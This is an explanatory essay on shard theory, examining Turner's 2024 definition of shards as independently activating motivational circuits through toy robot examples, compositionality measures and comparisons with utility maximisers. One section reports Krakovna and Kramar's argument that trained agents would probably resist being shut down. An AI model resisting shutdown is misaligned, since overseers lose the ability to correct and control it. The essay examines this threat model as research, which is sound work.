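# Shards as independently activating motivational circuits, and the problem of superposition

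## Shard theory and the demand for a precise definition

Shard theory is an account of how agents that learn from reward come to have values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who research AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set it out in 2022, focusing on humans but with AI systems also in view. They held that learning from reward normally gives an agent many influences on its decisions rather than a single goal. Each influence is active in some situations and not in others, and they called these influences shards. *Shard Theory*, an early overview by David Udell (2022), described the programme's aim as explaining how an agent's reinforcement history relates to the values it ends up with.

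### Some vocabulary, and a cleaning robot

A small neural network could steer a cleaning robot around a simulated flat. At each step, the network receives a camera image and outputs a probability for each of four moves. This function from images to move probabilities is the robot's policy, written π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. The policy depends on the network's weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts.

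In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a rule that issues a number, the reward, when certain things happen: say 1 whenever the robot reaches its charging dock. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that moves which led to reward become more likely. The simplest such algorithm, REINFORCE, makes this change for each move:

Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(a | o)

Here η is a small step size, R is the reward that followed, and the last factor is the change in the weights that most quickly raises the probability of the move the robot just made. Reward only scales the update, so if R is zero, the weights do not change. The network does not have to receive R as an input, and the formula does not guarantee that a trained network will represent R. Much of shard theory starts from this observation.

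While the network processes an image, each layer holds a list of numbers called the activation vector. Suppose one layer's activation vector is (1, 0.5, −0.2) when the dock is in view and (0.4, −0.3, 0.9) when it isn't. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space that represents some feature. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) can represent "dock in view" because its dot product with the activation vector is 1 when the dock is in view and 0 when it isn't. A circuit is a part of the network that does some identifiable job. For example, a circuit could consist of the weights that compute this dot product from the image and the weights that produce a high probability of driving forward when the dot product is high.

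A utility function assigns a score to each outcome. It might assign 10 to a charged robot and 3 to a clean floor. At every step, an agent that maximises a utility function picks the action with the highest expected score.

Suppose that the trained robot drives to the dock when the dock is in view and otherwise follows the left-hand wall, because in training the dock usually stood along that wall. With some ingenuity, one can write down a utility function that this robot maximises, but one can also describe it as having two habits with different triggers. Shard theorists prefer the second description, and they propose an account of how the habits form and grow into something more like values.

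### Juice

Pope and Turner defined a shard as a contextually activated computation downstream of similar past reinforcement. "Contextually activated" means that the computation runs only in some situations. "Downstream" means that it exists, or is as strong as it is, because reward followed when it ran in similar situations in the past. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, and credit assignment (whatever process picks out the thoughts responsible) strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person has a lasting inclination towards friendship, which is strongest in company similar to that in which it formed.

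The account assumes three things about the brain: the cortex starts out more or less random, it learns to predict its own inputs, and it also learns by reinforcement from reward circuits that the genes specify. One such circuit responds to the taste of sugar, and Pope and Turner's main example begins with that circuit in a baby who has a pouch of juice.

At first the baby grabs the juice pouch more or less by accident, tastes sugar, and receives reward. The reward strengthens a reflex to grab and drink juice that is in front of the baby. Meanwhile the baby's brain is building a model of the world in which objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. One day the juice is behind the baby, and the world model represents it there. The baby happens to turn around, sees the juice, grabs it by reflex, and tastes sugar again. The reward now also strengthens turning around when the world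 model places juice behind the baby, so the trigger is something in the world model instead of something the baby sees. Later the baby acquires crude planning rules, such as "if this movement would bring a juice pouch into view, make it", which grow stronger for the same reason.

The reflex, the turn and the planning rule are subshards, and the juice-shard is the collection of them. They belong together because they all push towards juice, as the baby's world model represents it, and were all strengthened when the baby got juice. The target is juice itself, not its taste or the reward signal. Pope and Turner thought most shards would be like this.

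A baby has other shards too, such as one that pushes it towards friendly adults. Without coordination, these shards would have the baby turn to the juice, then to the adult, then back to the juice. Reinforcement should gradually weed out this dithering because it brings little reward of any kind. The baby therefore develops a planner that must settle on one course of action, and shards influence the planner through what Pope and Turner metaphorically called bidding. When the juice-shard is active, it affects planning in whatever ways previously made plans that ended in juice more likely, and perhaps makes other plans less likely.

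Nobody had specified how these bids combine. Suppose the juice-shard has a strength of 2 and the adult-shard a strength of 1. Under one rule, the baby acts on one shard's bid at a time, chosen with probability proportional to e² for the juice-shard and e¹ for the adult-shard, so it goes to the juice about 73 per cent of the time and to the adult otherwise. Under another rule, each shard scores every plan and the plan with the highest total wins. Suppose the juice-shard gives 2 to fetching the juice, 0 to crawling to the adult and 1.5 to asking the adult for juice, while the adult-shard gives the same plans 0, 1 and 0.8. Asking now wins with 2.3, although neither shard scored it highest. Both rules fit the 2022 account, but they predict rather different behaviour.

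### A theory or a way of talking?

The account also left open how intelligent a shard could be. Pope and Turner estimated that most shards optimise about as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does, and said that shards are not full subagents, which are smaller agents inside the agent with their own goals and plans. In the wiki entry *Shard theory*, by contrast, the shards of a large network can be intelligent enough to play negotiation games with one another, which might explain why people procrastinate or change their values on reflection. Both descriptions can be true, of different shards or at different stages of learning, but a term that covers such different things gives little guidance on what to look for inside a network.

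Turner conceded part of this early on. Commenting on Jacy Reese Anthis's *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* (2022), Turner wrote that the name "shard theory" may have been a mistake and that the work had not yet reached the stage of precise predictions. Turner did claim some informal predictions, including that an agent should generalise competently in several different ways depending on where it is. For example, if the exit was always somewhere in the right half of its training mazes, part of the agent's policy may simply push it to the right, rather than the whole policy serving a single search for the exit. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* addressed the theory's imprecision differently, treating it as a set of related claims and judging each separately.

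Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was harsher, denying that shard theory was a theory or even a hypothesis. Ngo argued that, taken literally, it restates what many machine learning researchers assume by default, which is that neural networks are sets of heuristics. Ngo was most annoyed that shard theory's advocates had skipped the best question their own view raised, which is how rational agents arise out of shards. Low-level heuristics might combine into larger units, and those into larger ones still, each level more goal-directed than the one below, much as Marvin Minsky had pictured intelligence in *Society of Mind*. For example, a person's ordinary concern for other people can grow into a utilitarianism that weighs every action by its consequences. Ngo thought the advocates missed this question by insisting that shards are *just* collections of subshards, because they were so keen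 to refute the picture of the agent as a rational maximiser.

Another participant in that discussion liked the theory better but saw the same gap in it. The theory's account starts with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and bargain with each other, but it doesn't explain how the rules become such shards. The original puzzle of how a collection of heuristics becomes a rational agent therefore recurs at the level of the shards.

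Turner denied ignoring the question, having written about it once in some detail and discussed elsewhere how shards might converge on a common utility function. Turner also objected that "a set of heuristics" did not do the view justice. To Turner, that phrase suggests an ensemble of shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory is about heuristics that chain and interlock until they produce intelligence, and about the order in which they form. Turner mostly agreed about the hole in the middle. There was more to write, but Turner had burned out before getting past the introductory material, partly from hearing both that everyone already knew all this and that the intuitions weren't coming across, and had decided to get experimental results instead.

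This answers the charge of neglect better than the charge of emptiness. Shallow statistical functions surely differ from interlocking ones, but without a way to measure or test for interlocking, two people who disagree about which kind a network contains can't settle the matter.

### What type of thing is a shard?

The demand for a definition became most pointed in an argument about whether training makes an agent likely to resist being switched off. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assumed that the agent learns a goal, which they represented as a reward function. They supposed that training picks this function at random from all those that fit the agent's behaviour in training. They then considered a new situation in which the agent can shut down or carry on. If a goal favours shutting down, swapping the reward of the shutdown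 state with that of a state the agent can revisit for ever gives a goal that favours carrying on, provided the agent cares enough about the future. With n such states to swap, the goals that favour carrying on outnumber the rest by at least n to one.

Turner, whose earlier theorems the argument built on, did not dispute the mathematics but objected to the assumption that trained networks learn goals of this kind at all. In the cleaning robot example, a reward function that rewards reaching the dock in every training flat and the bathtub in every other flat fits the training data perfectly, as do countless others. A hypothesis that spreads probability over all of them assigns almost none to what the robot will actually do in a new flat. The looser idea that networks acquire motivations tied to obvious correlates of past reward, such as docks or left-hand walls, predicts the robot's behaviour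 much better.

Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, conceded that the assumption was strong but asked what should replace it. A utility function is a definite kind of mathematical object, and Krakovna wanted the same clarity about shards. She asked for a shard's "type signature", a programmer's term for the kinds of input a function takes and output it returns. Is a shard a policy, a utility function restricted to a particular context, or something else? Turner answered that the criticism stood whether or not anyone had a better formalism.

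Another commenter in the thread pointed out that an agent can act as if it maximised a utility function without having any component that stores one, just as a moving object has momentum whether or not it is labelled as having it. Turner accepted that one can nearly always find such a function after the fact, but replied that what mattered was predicting behaviour beforehand, and that for this purpose it is "better to be informal and right than to be formal and wrong".

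The critic in the thread replied that informality makes it hard to tell whether one is right, whereas a formal statement can at least be wrong in a way that everyone can see. Turner had used the word "motivations" without defining it. His account so far did not rule out that shards are contextually activated subagents, each with its own utility function, in which case shard theory might not conflict with the view it was meant to replace. The critic also thought it was a bad sign that the clearest summary of the theory had come from someone outside Turner's team.

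Turner responded by separating the hypothesis from the prediction. The intuitions behind a forecast may be hard to spell out, but anyone can check whether the network went where Turner had said it would. That is fair, but a correct forecast shows that the forecaster has good intuitions about networks, not that the network contains shards, unless somebody has first said what would count as containing them. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision, and said that this was the reason for starting a project on the internals of a maze-solving network, which had already made some headway towards a mechanistic definition. In May 2024 Turner proposed a definition based on motivational circuits that can activate independently. However, MATS's *Team Shard*, the page on which the research-training programme invites applicants to work with Turner in its Winter 2027 cohort, still lists formalising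 shard theory as an available project.

Fabien Roger, questioning the 2022 account, had asked whether sharding is a way of describing what neural networks do in terms people can follow, or a claim that a given network is of one kind and not another. Any such definition has to address this question. Networks of all sorts learn to respond to context, and Roger expected the network that evaluates board positions in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to be very context-dependent. The 2022 wording, which calls a shard a contextually activated computation downstream of reinforcement, is broad enough to cover a single artificial neuron in the cleaning robot that fires only when the robot sees a doorway, nudges it left, and has weights shaped by past reward. If that neuron is a shard, almost every trained policy has shards, and saying that a particular policy has them conveys very little about it.

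The wording also makes training history part of what a shard is. If the robot's weights were copied into a new network that had never received any reward, the copy would behave exactly as the original does in every flat, for the same internal reasons. Whether the copy has shards depends on whether the definition concerns the network's behaviour, the computations inside it, or the training that produced them.

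## The definition: motivational circuits that can activate independently

On 1 May 2024, Turner posted a definition on the forum LessWrong. A policy has shards if it contains at least two motivational circuits that can activate independently, and if the network represents their activation contexts compositionally. A circuit's activation context is the set of situations in which it is active. A representation is compositional if each factor contributes its own part to the network's internal state. Unlike the 2022 wording, this definition doesn't mention reinforcement, so a copy of a trained robot's weights has shards if and only if the original does.

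The definition requires at least two circuits, which excludes an agent that scores every outcome with one utility function. The word "motivational" should exclude circuits that only process information, though Turner admitted that nobody had defined it. Independence and composition are easier to define precisely, because a small example can express both in numbers.

### Two circuits in one robot

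The cleaning robot's habits of driving to a visible dock and otherwise following the left-hand wall aren't independent, because the wall habit is on exactly when the dock habit is off. A better candidate is a robot with one circuit that pushes it towards the dock and another that pushes it towards crumbs on the floor. Suppose that one layer's activation vector is

h = a·u + b·v

Here a is the strength of the dock circuit, b is the strength of the crumb circuit, and u and v are fixed directions. (A real layer would hold a good deal else on top of this.) Let u be (0.6, 0.8, 0), let v be (0, 0, 1), and let each strength be 0 or 1. The network then needs to be capable of four states:

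| Dock circuit | Crumb circuit | Activation vector | What independence demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | (0, 0, 0) | Neither circuit comes on just because the other is off |
| on | off | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | The dock circuit can come on without crumbs |
| off | on | (0, 0, 1) | The crumb circuit can come on without the dock |
| on | on | (0.6, 0.8, 1) | Neither circuit shuts the other off |

In the last row, later layers may steer the robot toward the crumbs every time, as long as the dock circuit stays active when they do, so the robot doesn't have to drive in two directions at once. Because u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, the dot product of h with u gives the strength a, whatever b is, and the dot product with v gives b.

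### What "independently" could mean

Turner's phrase "can activate independently" has at least three readings, and a network can satisfy some of them without the others.

On one reading, the circuits can activate independently if all four combinations occur in situations the robot actually meets. The answer then depends on the flats as well as the network. If every flat has crumbs around the dock and nowhere else, the robot never sees one without the other, and the two middle rows of the table never occur, although the same weights would produce them in a messier flat. Statistical independence is a stricter condition, and surely stricter than the word "can" implies. If the dock circuit is active 30 per cent of the time and the crumb circuit 40 per cent, both would have to be active together exactly 12 per cent of the time.

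Alternatively, an experimenter could intervene on the network directly to switch one circuit on or off without switching the other. This means subtracting v from h when the crumb circuit is on or adding v when it is off, much as researchers add steering vectors to language models. The experimenter can always make this change because an activation vector is a list of numbers. The test is whether subtracting v stops the robot from being drawn to the crumbs without changing how strongly it is drawn to the dock.

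The strictest reading concerns the code itself. Turning on the crumb circuit should change the activation vector in the same way whether or not the dock circuit is on:

h(1,1) − h(1,0) = h(0,1) − h(0,0) = v

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for models that process images and text. Each vector in a collection can be written as a sum of one vector per factor exactly when the difference between any two vectors doesn't depend on the components they share. The paper's factors were things like colour and object, but the result is purely geometric, so it applies equally to docks and crumbs. Having a fixed code for each circuit is therefore equivalent to satisfying the formula.

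A second robot fits some of the readings but not others. Its layer holds (0, 0, 0) when neither circuit is active, (1, 0, 0) for the dock alone, (0, 1, 0) for crumbs alone and (0, 0, 1) for both. All four combinations occur. Later layers can compute whether the dock circuit is active by adding the first and third entries, and whether the crumb circuit is active by adding the second and third. An experimenter can also switch the circuits separately. Adding (0, 1, 0) while the robot is heading for the dock gives (1, 1, 0), a state that the network never enters by itself, but both sums still come to 1. However, the layer has no fixed code for crumbs, because the dock alone, crumbs alone and both together each have their own entry. Turning on the crumb circuit changes the vector by (0, 1, 0) when the dock circuit is off and by (−1, 0, 1) when it is on, and these two changes are perpendicular.

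Turner requires representations to be compositional, which excludes this second robot at this layer. But Turner did not specify a layer. If the next layer computes the two sums and stores them as separate numbers, that layer's representation is compositional, and the robot qualifies.

### Measuring a compositional code

Neuroscientists had already developed a test that can tell the two robots apart, which *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) calls cross-condition generalisation performance. Researchers train a linear decoder, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, to detect one variable under some conditions. They then test the decoder under conditions left out of its training.

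For the robots, this could mean training a decoder to detect crumbs when the dock is out of view and testing it when the dock is in view. On the first robot, the decoder learns to use the third entry of the vector and gets every test case right. On the second robot, it learns to use the second entry. That entry is always 0 when the dock is in view, so the decoder always reports no crumbs and scores 50 per cent, which is chance. A decoder trained on all four combinations would have scored 100 per cent on both robots.

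Bernardi and colleagues applied the test to two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it, and correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images switched without warning between two contexts. The researchers recorded from 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. In one of the prefrontal areas, just after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder could identify the context about 90 per cent of the time, but the cross-condition score was at chance. So a variable can be easy to decode without having its own code that carries over from one condition to another. On trials where the monkey made a mistake, the cross-condition score for context was lower in all three areas, while ordinary decoding was not significantly worse.

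Bernardi and colleagues found the same gap in a small artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was large or small. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Ordinary decoders could recover every split almost perfectly, but only the two splits the network was trained to report passed the cross-condition test. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) also uses this test, training a decoder on the position of one agent in a game and testing it on the position of another.

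If "compositionally" in Turner's definition means exactly compositionally, the definition would exclude the code found in the monkeys' brains. Bernardi and colleagues compared their recordings with simulated codes in which the eight conditions sit at the corners of a box, which is what the formula gives with three factors instead of two. Decoders could pick out more groupings of the conditions in the real recordings than in any of the simulations. The real code was more like a bent box, though decoders for context and value still carried over.

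Artificial networks also fall somewhere in between. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measured how much of the variation in the internal vectors of image models a sum of one vector per concept could account for. It was 40 to 60 per cent, against 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline, and decoders for the models with higher scores did better on combinations of concepts they had not met in training. Uselis and colleagues also proved a link between decoders and the formula. Under standard training with yes-or-no concepts, suppose that decoders carry over to every unseen combination and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of examples they learned from. The code must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and turning different concepts on must move it in perpendicular directions.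 (Perpendicular directions are also behind the second fault Turner admitted, that exact composition seems to cap the number of shards at the width of the network.)

So it seems sensible to treat composition as a matter of degree and report a score. But all of these measures need labels. Bernardi and colleagues knew the context of each trial because they had designed the task. To use the test on shards, a researcher must already know which shards are active in each situation, and that requires either a definition of a shard or a good guess.

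### Other meanings of "compositional"

Turner's use of the word is rather narrow. In a broader definition, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, call a representation compositional to the extent that it is rich and yet has a short description in terms of parts:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

Z is the collection of activation vectors that a network produces over many inputs, and K(Z) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs Z. W lists the parts present in each input, and K(Z | W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Z when given W. With 20 shards that are each on or off, a network like the second robot's needs a table of 2²⁰ vectors, or about a million, whereas the formula needs only 20 directions. This makes K(Z | W) much smaller and the score much higher. A perfectly separated code is an extreme case,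 and codes in which the parts affect each other somewhat score lower. With only two shards, however, the table has four entries and the formula has two directions, so being compositional raises the score very little for a policy that barely meets Turner's minimum.

*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, nearly opposite definition, which compares the best model of a whole with the best models of its parts. It illustrates this with computer programs, where the model is the library of reusable functions that makes the program shortest. If one fragment of a program needs matrix multiplication and another needs the length of a vector, the best library for both together may define length using multiplication. That definition was in neither fragment's library, and the score measures how much of the joint library is new in this way.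 Two unrelated programs side by side score close to zero, because their joint library is just the two separate libraries combined.

If the robot's dock circuit and crumb circuit have nothing to do with each other, their separateness helps them qualify as shards under Turner's 2024 definition, but under the 2026 definition the combination has almost no compositional structure. Turner had told Ngo that the heuristics in shard theory interlock, yet his definition doesn't test for interlocking. If the two circuits shared one routine for driving to a visible object and differed only in the object, the 2026 measure could detect the shared routine, while Turner's would test only whether the circuits' contexts had separate codes.

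### Implementation, and the sweet-food problem

Turner drew two consequences from the definition. The first is that whether a policy has shards depends on how it works inside. The first and second robots could make the same move in response to every image, since later layers can recover the same two strengths from either code, but only the first robot has the kind of code Turner requires at the layer in question. Behaviour can suggest that an agent has shards, for example if it pursues different things in different places, but behaviour alone can't establish whether it does. This partly answers Roger's question, since at least at a given layer, some networks meet the definition and others don't.

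The other consequence, that the modeller chooses how finely to divide shards, is in tension with that answer. Turner observed that one might sometimes model a person as having an ice-cream shard and a cookie shard, and at other times as having a single shard for sweet food. But the definition requires at least two shards, and if the count depends on the modeller, this requirement may not exclude anything.

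Merging shards is harmless because the definition requires only that some division into two suitable circuits exists, and that division still exists when both circuits are described as one sweet-food shard. The network also limits how far a modeller can split shards. If ice cream and cookies both activate the same direction w, then h = (a + b)·w, and ice cream alone leaves this layer in the same state as cookies alone, so only one shard can be found there.

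Splitting is a real problem when the network does have separate codes. Suppose a third robot seeks only crumbs, and its network represents crumbs on the left and crumbs on the right along perpendicular directions. Crumbs can be on the left, on the right, on both sides or on neither, so all four combinations occur, and each code affects where the robot goes. On a literal reading of the definition, this robot has two shards, or dozens if its network divides the floor more finely, but most people would say that it has one motivation.

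The 2022 account could avoid this by grouping computations by the type of reinforcement event they led to, as *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* puts it. Fetching crumbs from the left and from the right earned the same reward, so both belong to one shard. If the same response to sugar rewarded both ice cream and cookies, those presumably belong together too. The 2024 definition leaves out the training history, so it can't be used to count shards this way.

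Compression might offer another way to choose the parts. In the measure that Elmoznino and colleagues proposed in 2024, the parts are whichever ones give the shortest description of the representation, so the modeller doesn't choose them. Finding the shortest description is intractable, so researchers would have to estimate it. In 2026, Elmoznino and colleagues left the right way to divide an object into parts as an open problem, and conjectured that it is the division in which the most new structure appears as the parts are combined. Even a perfect answer would only concern how the network represents crumbs, whereas the third robot's two codes count as one shard because both push it towards the same end. The choice of grain therefore depends on what "motivational" means.

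### What makes a circuit motivational?

Turner complained that the obvious definitions of "motivational" include every network whose outputs aren't constant. Suppose a circuit is motivational if its activity makes some action more likely. If a network's output ever varies, something inside the network must be varying and making some action more likely, so the network has a motivational circuit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a similarly broad notion in its behavioural selection model, an account of how training shapes what AI systems do. One of its examples is a circuit that raises the probability of grabbing trash when trash is near. This notion is good enough for explaining which circuits reward will strengthen, but as a definition of motivation it would include nearly everything.

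Three simple cases can test a narrower definition: a thermostat that turns on the heating when a room falls below 19 degrees, an edge detector in the robot's first layer that responds to sharp changes in brightness to help it see walls, and a baby's reflex of grabbing juice. The edge detector should surely not count as a shard, but the other two are less clear. In *Shard Theory*, Udell's example of a simple shard is a circuit, acquired from lollipops, that reaches for visible red disks, and Pope and Turner had compared most shards to thermostats. A definition that excludes everything this simple would therefore exclude much of what the theory was about.

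A circuit might count as motivational if it steers towards the same outcome from many different starting points. The edge detector fails because it doesn't steer towards any outcome. The thermostat passes because it brings a cold room back to 19 degrees whether someone opened the window for a minute or for an hour. The reflex passes in part, since it works for juice to the left or right of the baby's hand but not for juice behind the baby, and it's hard to say how many starting points are enough. This criterion also excludes the first cleaning robot's habit of following the wall, because the habit has no destination, but shard theorists would probably want to include it.

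Another option is to require that the circuit affect plans, which is closer to the 2022 picture of shards bidding for plans. This excludes thermostats and reflexes, which don't plan. But the baby in Pope and Turner's example acquired its first planning rules on top of reflexes, so the criterion also excludes the earliest stage of their account, along with every policy that maps images directly to moves. Worse, it includes the edge detector, because disabling it would make the robot plan a route through a wall. One could require the circuit to change how the agent ranks outcomes, not what it expects to happen. That makes sense for an agent with a separate planner and world model, but in many trained networks nobody knows how to separate the two.

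Experimenters would probably prefer a causal criterion, namely whether forcing the circuit on changes behaviour. All three devices meet it. Forcing the thermostat's switch on heats the room, and a false edge signal makes the robot swerve. This criterion alone therefore amounts to the same overly broad definition, though with better evidence about cause and effect.

The independent activation criterion works better when combined with steering, which requires that forcing the circuit on push the agent towards the same outcome wherever it starts. Forcing on the crumb circuit should send the robot left when the crumbs are on the left and right when they are on the right. The edge detector fails this test because a false edge signal might make the robot swerve in one room, slow down in another and do nothing in a third. The thermostat and the grabbing reflex still qualify as shards, which may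 be right, since the first shards were supposed to be very simple.

Even this combination wrongly includes some perceptual circuits. Before the robot can head for crumbs, some part of its network has to recognise them. Strengthening that part's activity makes the robot head for crumbs from anywhere in the room, and silencing it makes the robot ignore them, just as with the crumb circuit. But recognising crumbs is perception, not motivation. To separate the two, an experimenter needs to show the robot crumbs when it has no use for them, perhaps because its bin is full, and check which activity persists. If fetching crumbs always brought reward in training, the robot may never have learned to separate seeing crumbs from pursuing them, and one circuit may well do both.

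## How a policy with shards differs from a maximiser of one utility function

Turner illustrated the definition with a person who wants food and also wants to see their parents. Both wants can shape a single plan, such as driving to the parents' house in time for dinner. Turner's counterexamples were AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises one utility function, and a learned optimiser with a single goal. A learned optimiser is a network that training has turned into a planner. The cleaning robot would be one if its network simulated many routes and picked whichever collected the most crumbs. It would judge every route by the same criterion, so it would have no second motivational circuit to switch on or off.

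AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a description of a fully general reinforcement learner, one that starts out knowing neither how its environment works nor what earns reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI treats every computable combination of environment and reward as a hypothesis, and simpler hypotheses start with exponentially more probability. It then acts so as to maximise its expected total reward, averaged over all of them:

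value of π = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

Here π is a policy, the sum runs over the hypotheses ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected total reward from following π if ν is true. As AIXI gains experience, hypotheses that predicted badly lose weight.

An agent that maximises a single total like this can look as if it has several motives. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example. At each step an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1 or a perilous action with a reward of 2, but the perilous action has an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always playing safe is then worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always taking the perilous action is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so a maximiser choosing between these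 two policies picks the safe one. The calculation contains no separate fear of death that anyone could turn off, even though the agent might seem to both want reward and fear death.

### Ice cream and cookies

In the replies to Turner, the commenter cubefox asked how shards for food and parents differ from one utility function over four outcomes: both, food alone, parents alone, and neither. If the function assigns these outcomes 15, 10, 5 and 0, an agent that maximises it will also arrange dinner with its parents. Daniel Kokotajlo was puzzled by the same thing. People usually picture a utility function as having parts, say +10 for ice cream and +5 for a cookie, so shards would have to differ by activating independently. Kokotajlo guessed this means that a shard's circuitry fires only in some circumstances, whereas a utility function always adds up all its parts, but he wasn't sure.

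We can test the guess by imagining two agents at an ice cream van. Each can afford either one ice cream from the van or three cookies from a bakery round the corner, and knows the bakery is there. The summing agent always gives 10 points per ice cream and 5 per cookie. The on-sight agent uses the same points but counts cookies only while it can see some.

| In view | Agent | Score for ice cream | Score for three cookies | Choice |
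|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream only | Summing | 10 | 15 | Cookies |
| Ice cream only | On-sight | 10 | 0 | Ice cream |
| Both | Summing | 10 | 15 | Cookies |
| Both | On-sight | 10 | 15 | Cookies |

The agents choose differently only when counting the unseen cookies would change the decision. If the money bought a single cookie, both would choose ice cream every time.

The on-sight agent behaves more oddly if the shortest way from home to the van leads past the bakery. At home it can't see any cookies, so it wants ice cream. If it can predict its own behaviour, it knows that on this route it would see the cookies and buy them, which is worth nothing by its present scoring. It will therefore take a detour around the bakery, as long as the detour loses it fewer than 10 points. The summing agent would never give up points to avoid a shop.

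The example also helps to pin down what has to switch. Both agents score a plan as

score = w₁ · (ice creams) + w₂ · (cookies)

The summing agent's cookie weight, w₂, is always 5, although the number of cookies varies from plan to plan. The on-sight agent's cookie weight is sometimes 5 and sometimes 0. Suppose an experimenter makes the summing agent's network register one extra cookie in every plan it considers. Every score rises by 5, so the agent's choice doesn't change. But if the experimenter turns on the on-sight agent's cookie weight while only the van is in view, the agent leaves for the bakery. So the best answer to Kokotajlo is probably that independent activation concerns the weights of an agent's wants, not whether a plan would satisfy them.

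This answer works only under one of the stricter readings of "can activate independently". If the summing agent's network stores w₂ somewhere, an experimenter can set it to 0 as well. The summing agent differs from a policy with shards in that no situation it meets ever sets w₂ to 0.

### Counting what the agent has seen

One utility function can still produce the on-sight agent's choices if outcomes include what the agent has seen. For the single choice at the van, the function can assign 10 to ice cream, 15 to cookies that were in view when the agent chose, and 0 to cookies that weren't. A maximiser of this function makes the same choices in the table as the on-sight agent.

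But the obvious extension to several choices in a row predicts the wrong behaviour. If cookies count once the agent has seen them, a maximiser at the van will walk round the corner to look at them, because seeing them makes them count. An agent that wants cookies only when it sees them has no reason to do this.

A cruder function always works. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses it in a proof. The function assigns a reward of 0 to every action that the chosen policy would take in a given state and −1 to every other action. The on-sight agent then earns the maximum total of 0 for its usual behaviour, including the detour, and any other behaviour scores worse.

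However, the state must contain everything that the agent's choice depends on. The same paper gives "always go in the same direction" as a task that fails this condition. In a corridor, always going left and always going right would both have to be optimal. Both moves would then be optimal on every square, so switching back and forth would be optimal too. The problem disappears if the state also records the agent's last move. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) likewise explains that rewards can't express some tasks because a reward may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Wyeth and Hutter drop this restriction, extending AIXI to maximise any continuous utility function over its entire history of actions and observations. AIXI was one of Turner's two examples of an agent without shards, yet a suitable variant of it could behave just like the on-sight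 agent.

Random behaviour is a partial exception. A reward function over current states can permit playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, but it can't make that mixture uniquely best, because if all three are optimal then so is always playing rock. The same is true of the baby who picks between the juice and the adult at random, with fixed odds. Apart from such cases, no observer of their choices could tell a machine with two weights that switch from one with a long list of penalties for acting out of character.

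### Kwa's reply

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, doubted that shards were purely a matter of implementation. Kwa held that a shard activates in certain states and biases the agent towards certain actions, whereas a component of a utility function scores outcomes. An agent with shards can therefore be incoherent because it values different things when it is in different states, like the on-sight agent that pays to avoid the bakery. Its shards can also be shallow, so that it cares about actions or their immediate effects instead of their eventual outcomes. For example, an agent with a habit of reaching for cookies might reach for one behind glass. Kwa added that an agent with shards saves computation by not evaluating a whole utility function.

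The two kinds of incoherence are visible in behaviour. Kwa proposed looking for an agent whose preferences change over time in response to features of the environment that researchers can identify, such as the presence of cheese. The agent would otherwise be fairly rational, spending effort on things in proportion to their importance for its goals and mostly avoiding the Allais paradox.

In the usual version of the Allais paradox, people first choose between a certain million pounds and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million first and the chance of five million second. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 · u(1 million) is greater than 0.10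 · u(5 million), and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utility function for money allows both. More generally, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent's preferences between lotteries fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this theorem to whole trajectories as well as single outcomes.

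An agent that falls into the Allais paradox handles probabilities inconsistently wherever they arise, whereas a shard should cause inconsistent choices mainly around its own trigger, so Kwa's pattern is a sensible thing to look for. But the pattern is evidence against a single utility function only if researchers decide in advance what counts as the same outcome. The detour is inconsistent if a cookie is the same outcome whether or not the agent saw it beforehand, but it may be rational if seen and unseen cookies are different outcomes. Most people would surely treat them as the same, but this is a convention that a defender of utility functions can reject.

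Dividing a policy into separate modules saves computation. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* argues for modules because the computation needed for standard reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the number of things an agent must track. If ten objects can each be in ten places, a learner that treats every arrangement as a separate state needs ten billion table entries, while ten modules that each track one object need a hundred in total.

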